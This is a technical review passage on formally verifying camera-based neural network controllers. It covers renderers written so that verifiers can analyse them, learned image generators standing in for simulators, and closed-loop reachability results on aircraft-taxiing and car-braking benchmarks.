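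The work continued in CAISAR, the CEA platform with the higher-level specification language. *CAISAR* (2022) presented the platform as a single entry point to many verifiers, none of which can handle every problem efficiently. The platform builds on Why3, an established platform for verifying conventional software. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) reports that CAISAR can now translate a specification for nine tools, including α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Marabou.

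CAISAR's most useful feature for simulators is that a specification can feed one network's output into another. CAISAR combines the networks and any arithmetic in the specification into one larger network that ordinary verifiers accept. If the simulator g is itself a neural network, a user can therefore write the CAMUS property for a perception network p almost exactly as stated: for every s within given limits, the difference between s and p(g(s)) is at most e.

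Conventional simulators are harder to express in ONNX because they constantly check conditions, such as whether a van is in front of a pedestrian. ONNX has an "if" operation, but few verifiers support it, so Alberti and colleagues restrict the translation to simple arithmetic. They cite CAMUS only as earlier work on translating networks for solvers.

Even a simple calculation in front of a network can make verification much harder. The ACAS Xu networks expect rescaled inputs, so the contest's specifications use rescaled numbers instead of feet and radians. Alberti and colleagues wrote the properties in the original units and let CAISAR build the rescaling into the network. They checked ten properties, each on one network. PyRAT proved six within the time limit with the usual inputs, but only two with the rescaling included. With the rescaling, nnenum gave the same answers as before on seven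 properties and crashed on the other three. The Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that it had proved without the rescaling.

These problems arose even though the rescaling only subtracts a constant from each input and divides by another. Alberti and colleagues attribute PyRAT's timeouts to CAISAR handling the inputs one number at a time, whereas verifiers work best on whole tables of numbers. They traced the crashes to a known bug in nnenum and reported the problem with Marabou to its developers. A renderer would add far more calculation than the rescaling does, so these practical problems would also need solving.

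Feeding one network into another was no more successful. In one test, with an hour allowed for each tool, nnenum and PyRAT timed out, and Marabou's Python version reported that the property did not hold. In another test, which compared the outputs of two networks, every tool timed out. Alberti and colleagues did not report trying α,β-CROWN on the combined networks, although it solved all 21 problems in the contest benchmark that joins an image generator to a distance estimator. The timeouts may therefore reflect the choice of verifier, or the form in which CAISAR passes the problem on, rather than a basic limit.

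CAISAR is still in active development. It is written in OCaml, and the newest version in OCaml's package repository is 6.0. The change log in *package caisar* (2025) begins with the first public release in July 2022. Version 2.0 (June 2024) added the combination of several networks, and version 5.0 (December 2025) added robustness properties over a whole input domain. None of the changes listed up to version 5.0 adds a way to describe a simulator.

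The team's recent research has focused on what specifications can express. CEA List's *verification of neural networks a challenge to overcome* argues that researchers must address specification at the level of the programming language. *La confiance avec le contrôle* (Ardouin, Alberti and Girard-Satabin, January 2026) presents work on hyperproperties, such as global robustness, which compare several runs of a network.

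## Can a renderer itself be put inside the proof?

Girard-Satabin and colleagues left encoding the simulator g for later. Other groups have since written renderers in a form that verifiers can analyse, for scenes ranging from two painted lines to a photorealistic airport.

Most of a renderer is simple arithmetic, but a few operations cause trouble, the most basic of which is perspective. A camera with focal length f draws a point at horizontal position f·x/z, where x is the point's sideways offset and z is its distance. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and x/z is curved, so no ReLU network can compute it exactly over a range of distances.

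Occlusion causes a different problem. When a white van passes in front of a dark hedge, a pixel can jump from dark to white. Bound propagation encloses each operation between straight lines, and lines that enclose a jump must also allow every shade in between.

Some renderers also have to invert matrices. This involves dividing by a number that may be close to zero, so a small uncertainty about the camera can become a very large uncertainty about the image.

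### Drawing a runway with ReLU units

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) uses a handwritten camera model for an aircraft approaching a runway. The scene contains only the runway's two edge lines, which are 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long, and the camera produces black-and-white images.

A change of coordinates avoids the division. The new coordinates are the image positions of the two ends of a runway line, which replace the aircraft's position and pitch. Converting one set of coordinates into the other requires division, but drawing the line between two known ends does not.

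For each pixel, the network checks whether the line crosses any of the pixel's four edges. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. The side depends on the sign of an expression that is linear in the new coordinates, apart from one term that multiplies them, which Santa Cruz and Shoukry treat as an extra coordinate. ReLU units can compare signs because

|a + b| − |a| − |b|

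is zero when a and b have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs, and because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This takes 68 units per pixel for each line. A 16 × 16 image of both lines therefore needs 34,816 units, 136 times as many as the controller that steers the aircraft. A 224 × 224 image would need 6.8 million.

Joining the two networks gives a single network from the aircraft's coordinates to its steering command, and an ordinary verifier can check it. Santa Cruz and Shoukry divided the coordinates into 4,096 cubes and found that the controller kept the aircraft out of one unsafe region. Their analysis covered 20 steps of the aircraft's motion, or two seconds of flight. The verifier took 76 seconds per cube on average, and at that rate all 4,096 would take about three and a half days. They report times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500.

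The division has moved into the equations for how the coordinates change as the aircraft moves, and a separate part of the method has to bound its effect. Santa Cruz and Shoukry also state that their network produces the same images as the camera model. This can't be exactly true if the network contains only ReLU units, because its output changes continuously, while a black-and-white pixel switches abruptly. Near each switch, the network must produce shades of grey that the camera never records.

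### One range per pixel

Solid objects can hide each other, unlike painted lines. Computer graphics usually builds objects from triangles. The renderer projects every triangle onto the image, computes its colour and depth at each pixel it covers, and gives each pixel the colour of the nearest triangle.

In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues model the renderer exactly by dividing space into regions from which the camera records identical images. The network then needs to run only once per region, but complex scenes have far too many regions to compute.

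In *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues replaced the exact regions with *interval images*. An interval image gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value for red, green and blue, and these ranges cover everything the camera could record from anywhere in a region. If it is unclear which of two triangles is nearer, the interval has to include both triangles' colours.

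The algorithm follows a vehicle steered by a network that outputs a direction for each image. It runs the network on the interval image, finds every direction the network might output, moves the region of possible positions accordingly and repeats. If a path hits an object, the algorithm goes back to the starting positions that could lead there and divides them into smaller regions until it confirms the collision or rules it out. This worked in scenes with tens of thousands of edges, but only for a camera that always faces the same way.

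A small example shows what interval images lose. A white square one pixel wide sits on a row of five black pixels. Its left edge is at position t, which can be anywhere from 0 to 2, and each pixel's brightness is the fraction of the pixel that the square covers.

| Position of the square | Pixel 0 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
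| t = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t = 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| t = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Interval for all t | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each pixel's interval is as tight as possible, but together the intervals allow pixels 0 and 2 to both be white, which is a picture of two squares. They also allow a completely black row. The renderer never draws either image, because the brightness of the row always adds up to 1.

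Even a more powerful verifier couldn't prove that a detector always finds the square, because the interval image includes the black row. A good detector should answer "no square" for that row, so the property is false on the interval image even though it is true on every image the renderer draws.

The intervals also interfere with proofs about position. Let x₁ and x₂ be the brightness of pixels 1 and 2. The formula x₁ + 2x₂ gives the square's exact position for every t, but if both values can vary independently between 0 and 1, it can give anything from 0 to 3. The verifier therefore can't rule out a three-pixel error in a perfect position estimator.

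Cutting the range of t into pieces of width w lets us prove with intervals that the error is at most 2w, so a tolerance of 0.1 pixels requires 40 pieces. A real camera has three position coordinates and three angles, and cutting the range of each into 40 would give about 4 billion pieces.

Tracking how the pixels depend on t works much better. For t up to 1, x₁ = t and x₂ = 0. For larger t, x₁ = 2 − t and x₂ = t − 1. In both cases the estimate simplifies to t, so two pieces are enough to prove that the error is zero.

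### Bounding a photorealistic renderer

Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Rendering*, used linear bounds of this kind on *Gaussian splats*, which represent a scene as a collection of soft-edged, partly transparent blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. Software can learn these blobs from photographs. A Lego bulldozer takes about 57,000 of them. Li and colleagues say their method scales to over 750,000, and their largest scene, an airport, has 878,217.

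The method takes a range of camera positions and angles and computes limits on the colour of every pixel. It does this by working through the renderer step by step, using the bound propagation method CROWN wherever it can.

The renderer first computes each blob's position relative to the camera. If only the camera's position is uncertain, this calculation is linear and the bounds are exact. If the camera's angle is uncertain, the calculation includes products of uncertain numbers, which CROWN bounds above and below with linear functions.

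Next, the renderer projects each blob onto the image, which normally means dividing by its distance z. For a distance between 4 and 5 metres, suitable lines are

0.5 − z/16 ≤ 1/z ≤ 0.45 − z/20,

and they are never more than 0.0125 apart. For a distance between 1 and 5 metres, the same construction gives lines that are 3.2 apart at the far end, so a large range has to be cut into pieces. Li and colleagues postpone the division by multiplying through by the distance, which makes it part of the matrix inversion that follows.

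The renderer then computes how strongly each blob covers a given pixel:

a = o · exp(−½ vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

Here o is the blob's opacity, v is the offset from the blob's centre to the pixel, and Σ is a 2 × 2 matrix that describes the blob's shape in the image. The textbook formula for Σ⁻¹ divides by the determinant of Σ. Bounding the numerator and the determinant separately treats them as independent, and the resulting bounds are very loose when the determinant can be close to zero.

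Li and colleagues use a Taylor series instead. For a single number x, the idea is to choose a fixed reference x₀ in the middle of the range and set r = 1 − x/x₀. Then

1/x = (1/x₀)(1 + r + r² + r³ + …).

If x lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₀ is 1, r is at most 0.2 in absolute value. Stopping after r⁸ leaves an error of less than one in a million, and the terms up to that point need no division by an uncertain number. The same series works for a matrix that stays close enough to the reference matrix; otherwise, the method splits the range. In one example, the textbook formula gave bounds 1.22 wide and the series gave bounds 0.70 wide, while random sampling found a width of 0.66.

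Long, thin blobs remain difficult because their matrices are nearly singular. For one blob, an uncertainty of less than 0.004 in each entry of Σ let an entry of the inverse range from 38 to 52. Li and colleagues retrained the scene with a penalty on thin blobs and got much tighter bounds. A developer who wants proofs may therefore have to build the simulator with the verifier in mind.

Finally, the renderer blends the colours. It sorts the blobs by depth and reduces each one's contribution by the opacity of everything in front of it. Sorting is hard to bound when the depths are uncertain. Ji, Li and colleagues give an example in a second paper called *Abstract Rendering*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Two white blobs cover a pixel with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, and the second is always exactly one unit behind the first. The correct brightness is

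0.8 + (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.9.

Suppose the first blob's depth lies between −1 and 1, so that the second's lies between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so a verifier that handles them separately can't determine which blob is in front. It can only bound the strengths of the front and back blobs between 0.5 and 0.8 each, which gives a brightness between 0.6 and 1.2. The upper limit is brighter than white, and reaching it would require the front blob to add light with strength 0.8 but block light with strength 0.5.

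Both papers replace sorting with a comparison of every pair of blobs. The share of blob i's light that reaches the camera is

Tᵢ = product over all j of (1 − aⱼ · [dᵢ > dⱼ]),

where d is depth and the bracket is 1 if blob j is in front of blob i and 0 otherwise. For a fixed scene and camera, this gives exactly the same image as sorting. In the example, the difference in depth is always 1, so the order is certain and the brightness is exactly 0.9.

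If the camera's movement changes the order of two blobs, the bracket still jumps. The verifier must then split the range at the jump or allow for both orders. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, because doubling the number of blobs quadruples the comparisons. Li and colleagues process the image in small tiles and the blobs in batches. In their fastest setting, one 48 × 48 abstract image of a scene with pine trees took 91 seconds and about 21 gigabytes of graphics memory.

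### How loose are the bounds?

Li and colleagues measure looseness as the distance between a pixel's upper and lower colour limits. A gap of zero means the colour is known exactly, and a gap of 1.73 means it could be anything from black to white. They compare the average gap with the spread they found by rendering images from random camera poses.

| Scene | Change in camera pose | Pieces | Average gap, proved | Average gap, sampled |
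|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego bulldozer | 0.3 radians | 60 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Pine trees | 10 m | 200 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Airport | 0.001 radians | 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Garden | 5 cm | 1 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

Sampling misses some extremes, so the true gap lies between the last two columns. The differences are still large, especially where the method didn't divide the range. In 10 of the 13 tests, the limits for at least one pixel ran all the way from black to white.

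Li and colleagues report that their method is 2 to 14 times as fast as interval images for triangle meshes "while preserving precision". In individual tests on 49 × 49 images, with camera shifts of 1 to 3 centimetres, it was about 1.3 to 17 times as fast. Its average gap was never smaller than that of interval images, and in one test it was almost five times as large, although its worst pixel was usually better. The new method also covers rotation, and its speed leaves time to divide the range further.

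The NeurIPS paper then verifies networks and also covers *neural radiance fields* (NeRFs), in which a network gives the colour and density at every point of a scene. The renderer draws each pixel by sampling points along a line of sight from near to far. This order never changes, which makes tighter bounds possible.

Ji and colleagues moved a camera in a full circle around a model aeroplane, car or truck and checked whether a standard classifier always named the object correctly. They also moved the camera along a straight line and checked a network that estimates the object's position, with an allowed error of 20%. In both cases they divided the movement into small pieces. The table shows the share of pieces in which every sampled image passed, and the share for which they have a proof:

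| Network | Object and scene type | Camera movement | Passed in samples | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Aeroplane, splats | 360° | 96.0% | 74.5% |
| Classifier | Car, splats | 360° | 96.3% | 76.7% |
| Classifier | Truck, splats | 360° | 71.8% | 31.9% |
| Classifier | Car, NeRF | 360° | 75.9% | 42.1% |
| Position estimator | Aeroplane, splats | 6 m | 52.4% | 23.3% |
| Position estimator | Truck, splats | 1 m | 37.6% | 22.2% |
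| Position estimator | Truck, NeRF | 2 m | 75.1% | 70.0% |

For the aeroplane classifier, sampling found a wrong answer in 4.0% of the pieces, and another 21.5% remain undecided. These proofs have the form CAMUS proposed.

The set S of scenes they cover is very small, however, because only one number varies in each proof. For the splat scenes, Ji and colleagues divided the circle into 62,832 pieces. With the aeroplane 40 metres away, each piece covers 4 millimetres of the camera's path. The whole circle took 19 hours, and repeating it at 100 different heights would take about 79 days. The two papers also vary the colour, position or opacity of parts of a scene, but only to compute limits on the images, not to verify a network.

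The pieces are probably so small partly because the method gives each pixel its own limits, which Ji and colleagues list as a limitation. The verifier must therefore still handle images like the two squares. Ji and colleagues put the error from this looseness at up to 3% relative to sampling, which is hard to reconcile with their own results. For a 2-metre movement among the pine trees, the average gap was 0.27 with splats and 0.23 with a NeRF, compared with 0.06 in samples.

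The proofs also assume that the reconstructed scene matches the real one. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) calls the soundness of such scene models an open question.

### Scenes made of moving parts

A much simpler renderer is enough when a scene consists of a few flat parts. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, treat each part as a separate picture that can shift, rotate or change size. Their most difficult example is Acrobot, a standard control problem with two linked arms. The first arm's picture rotates with its joint, while the second arm's picture rotates and also moves with the end of the first arm.

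For each part, a tool called DeepG computes upper and lower limits on every pixel as linear functions of the angles and shifts. CROWN then combines the parts into one image and carries the limits through the controller. Because all the limits depend on the same few angles and shifts, the verifier keeps some of the relationships between pixels that interval images lose. The method uses the resulting range of commands to compute where the system could be at the next step, then repeats from there.

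Estornell and colleagues tested this on Acrobot, a pendulum and a cart that balances a pole. With colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, bounding the image took about 26 seconds for Acrobot, 17 for the cart and 4 for the pendulum. They describe the predicted ranges as useful for several time steps, but the ranges grow looser with each step, most noticeably for Acrobot's second arm. Larger images also tended to give looser results, possibly because they are harder to bound, or because the researchers trained a separate controller for each size and those for larger images behaved less predictably.

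The method needs a model of how the system moves and a scene that divides cleanly into parts. The parts also always overlap in the same order, so the method never has to work out which part is in front. This works for two arms drawn on a plain background, but on a street a pedestrian can walk behind a van and come out in front of it, and a turning car reveals a side that rotating a flat picture cannot produce. Estornell and colleagues consider the method well suited to training in simulation and say that real use would need further guarantees.

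## Can a learned image generator stand in for the simulator?

Hand-written renderers include steps such as sorting and matrix inversion, which verifiers handle badly. A neural network can learn to draw similar images using only operations that verifiers support. The developer collects images and records the state in which the camera took each one, such as the distance to an obstacle. The developer then trains a network to produce the image from the state, and this network stands in for the camera during verification.

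Joining the generator g to the perception module p, or to a complete controller, gives one network that takes a few physical quantities as inputs and outputs an estimate or a command. The property has the same form as in CAMUS, but g is now trained instead of programmed.

One state can produce many different images because the light changes and road markings wear away. Most generators therefore take latent variables z as extra inputs to account for these differences, so the image becomes x = g(s, z). The verifier has to cover every state in a range and every z in a box, where each latent variable has a lower and an upper limit.

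### One image at a time

Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020), in *Generate and Verify*, applied this idea to a network that estimates a car's distance from a lane marker. They recorded 10,000 images in AirSim, a driving simulator, and reduced them to 16 × 16 black-and-white pixels. Their generator has two inputs, the distance d and the car's angle θ to the marker. The property is

for all (d, θ) in the region, |p(g(d, θ)) − d| < ε.

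They divided the region into cells and ran an SMT solver on each one, with ε set to 0.25 and distances in metres. The resulting map shows where the estimator is provably accurate, where it fails and where the solver could not decide. Each counterexample is a distance and an angle, so software can use it without anyone looking at the image.

In a second experiment, Serrano and colleagues added a gap of varying width to the lane marker. Distance and angle do not describe the gap, so the generator learned to represent it with a latent variable, z. The verification covered values of z from −0.1 to 0.1, with a looser error bound of 0.5.

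α,β-CROWN's results in the verification contest showed that checks on single images are now practical for small generators. But an accurate estimate from one image doesn't establish that a car will stop in time, because stopping depends on hundreds of images in a row.

### From one image to the next

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) verified a closed-loop system that steers an aircraft as it taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network takes an 8 × 16 pixel greyscale image from a camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's offset from the centre line and its heading error. A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

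They trained the generator as part of a *generative adversarial network* (GAN). In a GAN, a second network learns to distinguish generated images from training images, and the generator learns to produce images that the second network mistakes for training images. They used 10,000 flight simulator images, all taken along the same 200 metres of runway. Two latent variables account for the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

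Most verifiers at the time required a plain ReLU network, so Katz and colleagues trained a smaller network to copy the GAN's images. They trained another small generator adversarially, but it produced only images from between the dashes. A proof based on it would not have covered any image with a dash in view, and the verifier would not have flagged the omission.

To catch such omissions, they used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could produce to each recorded image. In the worst match for the generator they chose, the angle of the runway's edge line was slightly off. The comparison used the training images, so it doesn't measure how well the generator covers new ones.

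The closed-loop analysis divides the possible states into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree, and works as follows:

1. For one cell, compute limits on the steering angle for every state in the cell and every z in the box.
2. Use the equations of motion to enclose all the states the aircraft could reach in the next step.
3. Mark every cell that overlaps this enclosure as reachable.
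4. Repeat from the marked cells.

If no marked cell ever lies beyond the runway's edge, the aircraft stays on the runway. If the set of marked cells stops changing from one step to the next, the result also holds for all later times.

Over-approximation compounds because each step adds some and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Suppose a vehicle's offset from the centre is x, and the controller corrects it by −x/2, so the next offset is x/2. If the offset starts between 0 and 1, the next one lies between 0 and 0.5. A verifier that bounds the correction separately gets a range from −0.5 to 0, and adding this to the original offset range gives −0.5 to 1. The width has grown from 1 to 1.5, although the true width has halved. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 wide, while the true range is about 0.001 wide.

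Small cells limit the overestimate. With cells 0.1 wide, the top cell, from 0.9 to 1, leads to the range from 0.4 to 0.55. This enclosure is wider than the true range of 0.45 to 0.5, but it is closer to the centre than the cell was, and after several steps only a few cells around zero remain marked.

In the taxiing analysis, the marked set started as every state within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of straight ahead. It shrank to a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and then stayed the same. Katz and colleagues also proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states. The exceptions are states near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards. The analysis can't determine whether the aircraft leaves the runway from there, but the aircraft probably has no time to turn back.

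### Joining several steps

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) reduced the over-approximation in two ways. *Composition* puts the equations of motion into the same calculation as the networks. In the small example, the verifier would then bound x − x/2 as a single expression and get the exact range. *Unrolling* joins two or three complete steps, each with its own generator, controller and motion, before rounding the result to cells.

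On the taxiing problem, the earlier method ends with 661 reachable cells. Composition reduces this to 383, and unrolling two steps reduces it to 240. When Cai and colleagues added the motion to the network as an extra layer, α,β-CROWN failed because its first rough bounds on the angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the motion equations is unbounded. They switched to nnenum, a tool that tracks how each output depends on the inputs, and combined it with a linear approximation of the motion and a bound on its error.

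They also introduced a harder problem, which has become the main benchmark for this approach. A car must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. The state consists of the car's distance from the obstacle, from 0 to 60 metres, and its speed, from 0 to 30 m/s. Twenty times a second, one network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 image, and another sets the brakes using that estimate and the true speed. A 100 × 100 grid divides the states into 10,000 cells of 0.6 metres by 0.3 m/s.

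Without unrolling, Cai and colleagues could not prove a single cell safe, even at 60 metres and almost zero speed, because the analysis rounds the car's position to whole cells. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in a step. But once it can cross into the next cell, the analysis counts every position in that cell as possible, including those 60 centimetres closer to the obstacle. After a hundred such steps, the possible positions extend 60 metres closer, so the analysis cannot rule out a collision.

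Unrolling two steps let the verifier prove 384 cells safe, and unrolling three raised that to 2,669. Simulation found collisions starting from 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. A fourth step would have made the combined network too large for the verifier to handle in practice.

Making decisions less often also leaves fewer cells undecided, because there are fewer roundings. The share of undecided cells fell from 38.7% at 20 decisions a second to 7.4% at 10 and 3.5% at 5. However, the car performs slightly worse at the lower rates.

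### What the latent variables cover

The latent variables of a GAN have no units. Katz and colleagues trained their GAN on values from −1 to 1, but cut the range to ±0.8 for the proof because images near the ends often contained visible faults. Cai and colleagues used four latent variables between −0.01 and 0.01. Neither range corresponds to stated weather or lighting conditions, so an engineer can't tell whether either one includes a low sun, or whether widening it would add realistic images or only distorted ones.

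Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latent variables, so their generator produces exactly one image for each state. They train it to be most accurate in the parts of the image that matter to the controller, and to produce images that lead the controller to act as it does on the originals. The second aim is specific to one controller, so a developer who changes the controller would have to retrain the generator or give up the match in behavior.

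One study compared a generator that produces one image per state with a GAN on three standard control problems and a braking car, using the same starting sets and verifier. The computed ranges were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the GAN. Part of this gain comes from better images, since the average squared pixel error was 3.2 to 16.6 times lower. The rest is harder to count as an improvement, because producing only one image per state gives the verifier fewer images to cover. If the paint is worn or the sun is low, a real camera will record a different image from the one used in the proof.

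The narrower ranges still contained a lot of over-approximation. Geng and colleagues measured where it came from by replacing the verifier's limits on the controller's commands with limits from dense sampling. On average, the image generator and the controller accounted for 67% to 78% of it, depending on the problem, and the equations of motion for the rest. The generator and controller accounted for more of it when the starting set was larger. The verifier therefore gains most from dividing the states in the direction that most changes the controller's commands, now or in later steps. On a pole-balancing problem with four state variables, dividing them this way reduced the undecided share from 22% to 8% within the same time limit. On a four-variable version of the braking problem, 56% stayed undecided.

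In an earlier version of the paper, the proof with the GAN gave the same verdict for every starting cell on a problem in which a car has to climb a hill. The paper's table suggests that the verifier certified every cell as successful, although about a third of them fail with the original images. Adding a safety margin, which can only reduce the number of cells certified as successful, lowered the reported recall, so a "positive" must mean a certified success. The paper gives the opposite explanation, that the GAN's ranges were so wide that the verifier could not recognise any successful cell.

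Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but give them physical meaning. They call their generator a *stochastic world model*. A world model is a network that learns to produce the observations an environment would give. Theirs has no random input, and in the colour version of the braking problem its only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. A proof over this range covers the images the generator produces for every altitude in it.

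The generator first turns the state into a set of feature maps, small grids of numbers from which it builds the image. The latent variable then rescales and shifts each map h as a whole:

(1 + γ(z)) · h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z. The same operation follows once more on the image itself. The design keeps the positions of objects tied to the state and lets the sun change only their appearance. It also keeps the verifier's task simple, since the only new operation is a product of two bounded numbers. The drawback is that a low sun also lengthens shadows, and a generator like this can only approximate that by fading fixed patterns in and out.

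Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames in one town of the CARLA simulator for their colour model, which took about 30 seconds to train. The table compares their generators with the earlier ones on frames they did not use to train their own. The pixel error is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns and equals 1 for identical images.

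| Problem | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small copy of a GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| Taxiing | World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grayscale | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
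| Braking, grayscale | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The taxiing comparison is convincing because the small copy of the GAN did worse than a world model a quarter of its size, even though it came from a GAN whose training data included the held-out frames. In the colour comparison, the world model had an advantage because it received the true altitude of the sun for each frame, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the middle of their range. Without that help on the grayscale problem, the world model reduced the pixel error by 10%, compared with 38% on the colour problem. The data behind the two braking GANs are unpublished, so they may have learned from somewhat different scenes.

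Even the best braking generator has an error of 0.1181, which is about 30 of the 255 brightness levels and many times larger than the 2-level changes in typical local robustness proofs. All of these generators also learned from simulated images, so there is a further gap between their images and those from a real camera.

The box of physical conditions is the easiest of the three to connect with an operational design domain, because a developer can state it in degrees of sun altitude. However, it covers only the conditions that somebody chose to vary, and this model has no latent variable for rain, fog or other traffic. A noise box might include some unplanned variation from the training images, but nobody can say what that variation is.

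### Proving the braking system cell by cell

Akinwande and colleagues ran their verification procedure on two versions of the benchmark. The first uses the grayscale GAN that Cai, Fan and Bak released, so the results are directly comparable. The second uses the colour world model. For each cell, the procedure tries the following analyses until one of them gives an answer:

- *Falsification* simulates thousands of random starting states and latent values from the cell and looks for a collision.
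- *Forward analysis* encloses the states the car can reach at each step, until the enclosure shows that the car has stopped. If the result is too loose, the procedure adjusts the linear limits and splits the cell, as in branch and bound. It used at most 36 pieces per cell, except for three grayscale cells that it split into 144.
- *Symbolic analysis* joins several steps into one calculation, like unrolling.
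- *Backward analysis* starts from the collision and encloses the states that could lead to it. If the states from the forward analysis lie outside this set at some intermediate step, the car is safe.

The last analysis does not follow the car all the way to a stop, because in this benchmark the car slows by 2.53 m/s every second even when the brakes are off. A car travelling at 5 m/s therefore stops within about 5.1 metres whatever the network does. Once the forward analysis has shown that the car has slowed to 5 m/s with at least 6 metres left, no further images need checking.

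The analyses decided the following numbers of cells:

| Result | Grayscale GAN | Colour world model |
|---|---|---|
| Collision found by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Proved by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Proved after adjusting limits and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Proved by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Proved by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Total proved | 6,536 | 4,677 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

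On the grayscale version, the procedure decided every cell, including those that Cai and colleagues had left open. It took 1,043 hours on H100 graphics processors, and about 1,030 of those hours went to the previously open cells. The earlier method took 374 hours on unspecified hardware.

The colour version had used 550 hours at the time of publication. The procedure had not yet reached 1,822 of its 1,825 undecided cells, so those 1,822 don't count as failures. Since the last fifth of the grayscale cells took 880 of the 1,043 hours, Akinwande and colleagues expect the full colour version to need about 3,600 hours. They could not run their procedure with the earlier colour GAN because the problem did not fit in an H100's memory. Cai and colleagues had decided most of the cells with that GAN, but only for a car that makes 10 decisions a second.

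The proofs assume that rounding errors in the software that computes the limits do not make those limits wrong. Akinwande and colleagues compare results at two levels of precision to detect such errors, but they do not claim that their proofs are sound despite them.

### Which cells depend on the camera?

A cell is falsified if at least one simulated run starting in it ends in a collision. The procedure marks the whole cell as unsafe, even though other states in it may be safe, so that the proved region contains only safe states. The simulated runs use generated images rather than recorded ones. The latent variables can take a new value at every step, so a collision may depend on the sun jumping from the horizon to the zenith within a twentieth of a second. Allowing such jumps makes the proofs stronger than necessary and the falsifications less informative.

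Most falsified cells say little about the network, because they contain states from which no braking could stop the car. Full braking adds 5.40 m/s² to the 2.53 m/s² of natural slowing, for a total of 7.93. From speed v, the car then needs at least

v²/(2 × 7.93)

metres to stop, plus a little for the time between decisions. At 20 m/s this is about 25 metres, so a car at that speed 20 metres from the obstacle will hit it even with perfect perception.

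About 3,300 of the 10,000 cells contain at least one such state, or roughly 95% of the falsified cells in each version. The network or the generator caused the other 150 to 200 falsifications in each version, or slightly more, because random sampling can miss unrecoverable states that occupy only one corner of a cell.

The same calculation with the brakes off shows which cells are safe regardless of the network. Braking can only slow the car, so it always stops within about v²/(2 × 2.53) metres, plus a small addition for the time between decisions. About 3,775 cells contain only states from which the car stops safely without braking.

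This is almost the same as the number of cells that backward analysis proved in the grayscale version, 3,774. The paper doesn't say that they are the same cells, but the match is unlikely to be chance. If they are, these proofs needed no information about the images. The same would then be true of the proofs for Cai and colleagues' 2,669 cells, which are all among the 3,774. At least 1,100 of the cells they left undecided are safe with the brakes off, which suggests that much of their difficulty came from rounding positions to cells and not from the camera.

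That leaves about 2,900 cells, or 29% of the grid, in which the network's braking decides whether the car stops in time. On the grayscale version, Akinwande and colleagues proved about 2,760 of them safe. The earlier method may have proved none, so this is a much larger advance than it appears from the headline result. On the colour version, they proved at least 900 safe. They correctly state that the procedure resolves over 80% of the colour benchmark, but in about 71% of the grid the images can't affect the outcome.

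### The cost of attention layers

The colour results come from a modified system. The released benchmark estimates the distance with a network that contains attention layers, which are hard for verifiers to bound, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional network for the main experiment. To measure how attention affects verification, they separately tested three distance estimators on the same block of 100 cells, with about 10 hours of computing for each. The block covers distances from 10.8 to 16.8 metres and speeds from 8.7 to 11.7 m/s, where the car has to brake to stop in time. If the block was finished before the time ran out, the run continued with other cells.

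| Distance estimator | Parameters | Average error | Cells proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Released size, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

Attention roughly doubles the verification time per cell when the networks are similar in size and accuracy. The full-size estimator takes about an hour per cell, while the convolutional one takes five minutes, but the full-size estimator's average error is less than half as large. A developer who chooses the easiest network to verify is therefore verifying a car that judges distance less accurately.

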